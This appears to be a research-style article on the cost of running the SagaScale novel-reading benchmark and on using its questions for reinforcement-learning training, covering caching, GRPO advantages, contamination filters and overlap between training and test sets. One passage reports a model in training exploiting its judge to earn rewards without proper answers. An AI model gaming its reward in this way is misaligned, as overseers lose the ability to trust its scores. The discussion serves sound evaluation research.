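Zhang and colleagues' costs work out at about $3.80 per million tokens for GPT-5.5 and $1.60 for GLM-5.3, which they ran on rented hardware. At those rates, a full run of SagaScale would cost about $1,250 with GPT-5.5 or $530 with GLM-5.3. That is affordable for one model, but a team testing 16 configurations would pay many times as much. Cost can also make results less precise by limiting the number of questions, as it did when GPT-5.5 answered only 337.

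Most of this expense comes from rereading the same books. The 103 novels contain about 27 million tokens, but a model that rereads the text for every question goes through the *Three-Body* series 55 times, which alone takes 30 million tokens. Caching avoids this by storing the processed book after the first question and reusing it for the rest, provided that every prompt begins with exactly the same text. SagaScale's prompt is suitable because it puts the book before the question. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) likewise treats the cost of indexing a book as a one-off expense spread over all the questions about it.

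If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a run of SagaScale would cost as much as 57 million ordinary tokens, about a sixth of the original amount. Another question about a cached book would cost a tenth as much as a question about a new book of the same length.

But the cheaper question is also less informative, because it shares a book with others. If ρ is 0.1, no number of extra questions about SagaScale's 103 novels could make them worth more than 1,030 independent ones (103 / ρ). For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of questions per book is:

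m = √((B / Q) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

B is the one-off cost of a book and Q the cost of each question about it. With the cached price above, B is nine times Q, so the best number of questions per book is nine when ρ is 0.1, close to SagaScale's average of 11. If the aim is to compare two models and pairing reduces ρ to 0.02, the best number rises to 21. Finding and preparing new books also takes work, which raises the number further. SagaScale's average is therefore reasonable, but its questions are spread too unevenly across books. Moving some of the effort from the novels with more than 40 questions to the 20 English novels with three or fewer would make its scores more precise at little extra cost.

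Caching also makes it cheap to ask the same question several times. In one of Miller's examples, taking four replies per question instead of one halves the variance of the score, though no number of replies could cut it by more than two thirds. Du and colleagues took one reply at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A model that would normally get a question right 60% of the time may then get it right every time, so its score on that question no longer reflects the 60% rate.

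## Why a heavily filtered benchmark makes a poor training set

Developers can use questions with known answers to train a model to read novels better, but Du and colleagues say that SagaScale's 1,124 question-answer pairs, though enough for testing, are too few for training. They collected the novels and the links to encyclopedia pages by hand, which limited the number of books, and their contamination filter then removed most of the questions. They suggest that one round of filtering with one model might be enough for training data, but they didn't try it.

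### How many questions training studies use

SagaScale has already supplied a small part of one model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained MEMENTO, their small book-searching model, on about 17,000 questions over 600 books. The questions came from LiteraryQA, NovelHopQA and the English part of SagaScale. The team used about 80% of each dataset for training, so SagaScale supplied roughly 500 questions, or 3% of the total.

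*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) used 46,000 books, scientific papers and pieces of computer code, each between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens long and paired with one question. A model wrote several questions about each document, and the team kept the one that a model judge rated highest. Pham and colleagues used CLIPPER to generate 19,000 claims about 479 public-domain books, and trained models on 16,000 of the claims. At five cents a claim, the whole set cost about $950, not much more than the computing time for one training run, which cost about $800.

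Other training sets mix fiction with different material. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, describes 14,100 examples based on texts including novels, company reports, code and dialogues. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) assembled about 23,000 examples for *GoLongRL*, covering nine kinds of task, from finding a single fact to ranking and summarising.

| Data | Questions or claims | Texts | Length in tokens |
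|---|---|---|---|
| SagaScale | 1,124 | 103 novels | Median 228,000 |
| *QwenLong-L1.5* | 14,100 | Mixed documents | Mean 34,000 |
| CLIPPER | 16,000 | 479 books, including those for testing | Mean 90,000 |
| MEMENTO | 17,000 | 600 books | 70% of books over 90,000 |
| GoLongRL | 23,000 | Mixed documents | Up to 256,000 |
| LongRLVR | 46,000 | 46,000 documents | 8,000–64,000 |

SagaScale's pipeline produced 11,584 pairs before any filtering, still fewer than any other set in the table. Looser filters alone therefore wouldn't be enough, because the small number of books limits the set as much as the filtering does.

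Some useful training sets are much smaller, though. Do, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, trained two models on 922 questions about Wikipedia tables. Average scores on five long-context tests rose by 6.3 percentage points for the larger model and 3.4 for the smaller one. But each question came with a worked solution for the model to imitate, typically about 1,500 tokens long, whereas SagaScale provides only a name, a number or a short phrase.

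*InfoMem* (2026) used 512 questions without worked solutions, but only to compare training methods under equal conditions on a very small model. The predecessor of QwenLong-L1.5 used 1,600 examples. Calling a small training set "insufficient" is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the word fairly describes what SagaScale could contribute to a training run like MEMENTO's.

### Why a model must sometimes succeed

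Pham and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions. SagaScale has no written solutions, so it is better suited to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program or a judge marks the attempt, and training makes attempts that score well more likely.

A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

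Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Zhang and colleagues used groups of 16. The next table shows the advantages in such a group if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
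|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When all 16 answers are right, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. The same is true when all 16 are wrong. Either way, the model has worked through a book 16 times and learned nothing about how to answer the question. (MEMENTO's reward also has smaller parts for formatting, note-taking and well-judged confidence, so it could still learn something about those.)

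If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is:

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 1%, only 15% of groups are mixed. The share rises to 56% at p = 5% and is at least 81% for any p between 10% and 90%. A test can include questions that today's models always miss, because better models may answer them later, but those questions are useless for training until the model being trained begins to get them right.

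Lv and colleagues measured how many of their examples met this condition. A 4-billion-parameter model always succeeded on about 31% of them and never on 11%. Around 42% of the examples would therefore have taught that model nothing at the start of training. The share it always gets right should grow as it improves, so a training set needs many more questions than the model will learn from at any one time.

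SagaScale's difficulty seems about right for a small model. Qwen3-8B, which Zhang and colleagues trained to make MEMENTO, got 14 of their 37 SagaScale test questions right before training. But a training run would use up SagaScale's questions quickly. MEMENTO's run took 222 steps of 256 questions each, or about 57,000 groups of attempts and 909,000 attempts in total. That was three passes through its own training questions, but would be about 51 through SagaScale. After so many repetitions, the model might have memorised the answers, and a rising reward would no longer show that it was reading better.

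Reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill, like a correct answer, only if it already appears occasionally in the model's attempts. MEMENTO depends on its own notes, because its context window is too small for a whole book. Before training, only about 6% of Qwen3-8B's attempts contained useful notes. When Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly, the model almost stopped continuing from its notes within 20 steps, and its final score on their tests was 57.5%. When they first trained it to imitate about 6,000 solutions with good notes, it scored 66.3% after the same reinforcement learning.

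Questions that are too narrow for a good test can also be useful in training. Pham and colleagues trained one model only on claims about single chapters and another only on claims that combined several chapters. The first did better on both kinds of claim, but only by about four points. They suggest that models of this size struggle to reason over a whole book, so the simpler claims may have been closer to what the model could already do.

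### Variety and marking

Ten questions about one novel give a model less varied practice than ten questions about ten novels. *Learning to Remember* (2026) therefore samples at most ten questions per text from collections that have many questions about each text. SagaScale's 55 questions about the *Three-Body* series would make up 5% of a training set made from the whole benchmark.

Lv and colleagues argue that a variety of tasks matters too. They trained a small model on 8,000 of their examples, and it averaged 62.2 on six tests, compared with 56.1 when trained the same way on QwenLong-L1.5's data. Most of that 6.1-point lead comes from one test, MRCR, in which a model has to find a particular item among similar ones in a long conversation. Without MRCR, the lead is 2.0 points, so the evidence for variety is weaker than the overall average suggests.

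Another problem is that a judge which works well in a test may fail during training, because the model makes hundreds of thousands of attempts and repeats whatever earns a reward. In early runs, Zhang and colleagues often saw their model exploit the judge, earning rewards without giving a proper answer. They added checks for hedged, ambiguous and overlong replies.

About 5% of SagaScale's reference answers are probably wrong, which causes a different problem. If none of the 16 attempts matches a wrong answer, the question is merely wasted. But if only one attempt matches it, that attempt has an advantage of 3.87, the largest in the table, and training pushes the model strongly towards the mistake.

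Lv and colleagues guard against this by discarding machine-written questions that two models, one small and one larger, rarely answered correctly. The filter must also remove some difficult but sound questions, which may make the data less useful for training. When Chen and colleagues removed hard questions from their training data, the benefit of their other filtering nearly disappeared.

### When memorised questions do harm

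The advantage formula also shows which memorised questions are harmful. If a model always remembers the answer, all 16 attempts are right and the model learns nothing from the question, which wastes computing time but does no other damage.

A half-remembered answer is worse, because it teaches the model to rely on memory instead of reading. Suppose a model being trained on *Great Expectations* recalls the name of Pip's benefactor in 5 of 16 attempts, without finding the evidence in the text. Each of those 5 attempts has an advantage of about 1.5, so training makes similar attempts more likely.

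An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how easily a model can mix recall with reading. Their trained model was asked where Josiah, a character in *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. While searching the novel, it wrote "my memory suggests a trip to America" and then answered New York. The judge marked this wrong. The model went back to an earlier note, tried again and gave the expected answer, Paris.

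Chen and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer did little to improve how models located evidence. The share of relevant passages their model identified soon stopped rising, which limited its accuracy. Their mathematical explanation is that the model gets very little feedback about each passage. Suppose a question needs three passages, and the model independently picks each one 10% of the time. Finding the third passage helps only if the model has also found the other two, which happens 1% of the time.

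Their solution is to have the model list the passages it relied on before it answers, and to reward the list as well:

reward = a + 0.1F + 0.9aF

Here, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. F measures how well the list matches the passages marked as evidence, from 0 to 1, and penalises missing passages more than extra ones. A right answer recalled from memory scores 1 with no correct passages and 2 with a perfect list. Even if all 16 answers are right, the model can still learn from differences between the lists.

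A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 46.5% on LongBench v2, compared with 39.8% when the same training rewarded only the answer. The method wouldn't work on SagaScale as it stands, because nobody has marked the evidence for its answers. Someone building a new dataset could record the three passages given to the model that writes the questions, although some of them may not be relevant.

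*LongZero* (2026) avoids the problem by using invented material. The model being trained plans a fictional world, writes long documents about it in different genres, and writes questions that combine facts from several of them. Because the world is new, the model can't have memorised it. However, a small model's documents are probably much simpler than a novel.

For a developer who prefers real novels, it matters whether the model in training has memorised the answer, not whether Gemini has. Even models of similar size differ greatly in what they have memorised, and one with 8 billion parameters may well have memorised nothing about a minor character whom Gemini 2.5 Pro can recall. SagaScale's filter has to delete questions about that character because Gemini is among the models being tested, but they could be good questions for training the small model.

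### How many questions a looser filter would leave

Filtering with one model, as Du and colleagues suggest, would keep more questions, but how many more depends on how much their four filter models' knowledge overlaps. Between 6,917 and 11,584 pairs must have reached the contamination filter, and 1,124 passed. The next table estimates how many would have passed if only one of the four models had been used, assuming that the four models have about equal knowledge.

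| Overlap in the four models' knowledge | Share kept by one model | Pairs kept by one model |
|---|---|---|
| None: successes are independent | 56–63% | 4,400–6,500 |
| Partial | 33% | 2,300–3,900 |
| Complete: all know the same answers | 10–16% | 1,124 |

The middle row is an invented example. It assumes that two thirds of the questions are well known, and that each model has a 90% chance of answering a well-known question correctly and a 20% chance with any other. Filtering with four models would then leave about 14% of the questions, which fits SagaScale's figures.

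On the middle estimate, a one-model filter would yield 22 to 37 questions per novel, compared with 11 in SagaScale. Matching MEMENTO's 17,000 questions would then take 450 to 760 novels instead of about 1,560. That is still far more than 103 novels, but Pham and colleagues found 479 books without relying on encyclopedia entries. Du and colleagues tried all four filter models on every question, so they could replace these estimates with exact counts by publishing each model's verdicts.

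A smaller filter model would probably leave even more questions. *MemAgent* (2025) tested two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 HotpotQA questions without showing them any text. It dropped a question if either version answered it perfectly in at least one of two attempts, which removed about half of them. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) filtered questions from the same dataset in *PARSER*, using Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models they later trained. They kept 32,768 of 41,027 questions, or 80%.

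The difference between 50% and 80% may be due more to how the teams prompted and marked the models than to differences in the models' knowledge. Also, HotpotQA's questions are about Wikipedia articles, not novels. If a small model kept a similar share of SagaScale's pairs, between 3,500 and 9,300 would remain.

Filtering with the model being trained makes the most sense, because only its own memory can distort what it learns. The developer could give it 16 attempts at each question without the book and delete any question that it answers correctly at least three times. This rule would delete 90% of the questions whose answers the model remembers 30% of the time. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, the rule would delete only about 4% of the questions that the model doesn't know.

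The same approach would be unfair in a test, because each model would face different questions. In training, the developer only has to repeat the filter when moving to a new model.

### What experiments have compared

None of the experiments in *LongRLVR*, *QwenLong-L1.5* or *GoLongRL* isolates the effect of a closed-book filter. To do so, a team would have to train the same model with and without the filter and change nothing else.

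In the closest experiment, Chen and colleagues removed questions that a model could already answer well with the full text, then trained it on the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.6% on LongBench v2, compared with 35.6% without the filter. Because the model had the text, the filter removed questions that were easy to answer by reading as well as those whose answers it had memorised, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. LongBench v2 also has only 503 questions, so the three-point gap has a standard error of about two points and could be due to chance.

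*QwenLong-L1.5* includes a closed-book filter. Another check adds irrelevant documents and deletes questions the model can then no longer answer. These filters, the removal of duplicates and other steps cut the set from 42,700 examples to 14,100, about a third of the original number. But the paper compares ways of calculating advantages and adjusting the training, so its comparisons don't show what the closed-book filter contributed.

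Lv and colleagues describe no closed-book filter, yet training on their data raised a small model's average by 9.2 points. Pham and colleagues also got large gains from well-known public-domain books without filtering out memorised claims. They report that the models' possible exposure to the books made no difference to scores before training. That is reassuring about the test, but it doesn't show whether the models learned less from memorised claims.

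So a closed-book filter isn't necessary for training to work, and nobody in these studies has measured whether it helps. A well-funded group could afford to test this directly by training the same small model on three equal-sized sets from the same novels: one unfiltered, one filtered with the model itself, and one filtered with four leading models. At the rates Zhang and colleagues quote, a reinforcement learning run like MEMENTO's costs about $8,000. Detecting a three-point difference between two of the trained models would take roughly 1,600 test questions about other novels.

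### Using one pipeline for training and testing

A builder can use the same pipeline to produce both training and test questions, as long as no book appears in both sets. Splitting the questions at random could put questions about the same book in both. A model trained on ten questions about *Villette* learns facts about its plot that may help it answer an eleventh.

Zhang and colleagues split their three training datasets by book, and Pham and colleagues kept CLIPPER's test books out of training. A builder also has to check whether the same novel appears in different datasets. For example, *Mrs Dalloway* is a source for both SagaScale and NovelQA, which Zhang and colleagues used only for testing. A novel and its sequels should also stay in the same split, because they share characters and the sequels often retell earlier events.

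Searching for copied text doesn't catch this kind of overlap. Lv and colleagues discard a training question if it shares a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark question. This filter would keep "Who secretly pays for Pip's education?" even if the benchmark contained "Which convict turns out to be Pip's benefactor?", although both questions test the same fact.

Training and test questions made by the same pipeline share a style, even when they come from different books. CLIPPER's results show how much this can affect scores. The table gives the percentage of claim pairs that models judged correctly before and after training, compared with 25% for guessing.

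| Model and training data | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, books | 27.9% → 76.0% | 16.5% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 51.0% → 73.9% | 24.1% → 32.4% |
| ProLong 8B, books | 34.5% → 75.0% | 16.9% → 32.3% |
| ProLong 8B, short stories | 34.5% → 63.0% | 16.9% → 24.1% |

Llama gained 48 points on claims from the same pipeline as its training data, but only 16 on NoCha's reader-written claims. Its NoCha score is still 7 points above guessing, probably in part because CLIPPER's outlines lack many of the details that NoCha tests.

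For the version in the last row, Pham and colleagues generated claims from stories averaging 742 tokens, so this training included no books. The model still improved about 70% as much on CLIPPER's test as it did with training on books, but it did no better than guessing on NoCha. (The ProLong scores before training come from a slightly different version of the model.) Much of the improvement on CLIPPER's test therefore seems to come from learning how to judge this type of claim, which doesn't require reading a long book.

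A shared pipeline doesn't always inflate scores this way. Do and colleagues' larger model gained 3 to 7 points on a held-out part of their data, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. It gained 5 to 10 points on LongSeal, a separate test with misleading documents.

Du and colleagues published their pipeline's code, which lets developers train for the benchmark without copying any of its questions. They could run the code on the same 103 novels and encyclopedia pages and get thousands of new questions about the same events. If they chose other novels, their models would still get used to SagaScale's short answers and to questions that tend to link two parts of a plot. This isn't necessarily cheating, and it might even teach the models some reading skills. But a higher score would no longer show how much of the improvement carries over to other questions about novels.

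Developers can also adapt their training to a benchmark by watching the scores. When Lv and colleagues saw their model doing badly on MRCR, they added examples aimed at remembering long contexts and combining facts, and its score rose from 40.7 to 67.5. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the final MRCR score is no longer an independent check. They also put questions from another benchmark, LongBench Pro, into their training set, so models trained on that set can't be fairly tested on LongBench Pro. The same now applies to MEMENTO and most of SagaScale's English questions.

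Zhang and colleagues used one judge for training and another for testing, so answers that exploited a flaw in the first wouldn't automatically raise the reported scores. They also tested on NovelQA, which supplied no training questions. MEMENTO beat the untrained model by 25 points there, compared with 35 on LiteraryQA and 44 on NovelHopQA, which both supplied training questions. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gain on NovelQA is good evidence that MEMENTO learned more than the style of its training questions.

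It is less convincing to argue that models are unlikely to have memorised NovelQA's copyrighted books because the dataset doesn't release them, since pirated copies of published novels reach training data anyway.

A builder who releases a question generator could hold back a few dozen novels and have readers write questions about them. If a model's score rises on the generator's questions but not on the readers', the model has probably learned the generator's style.
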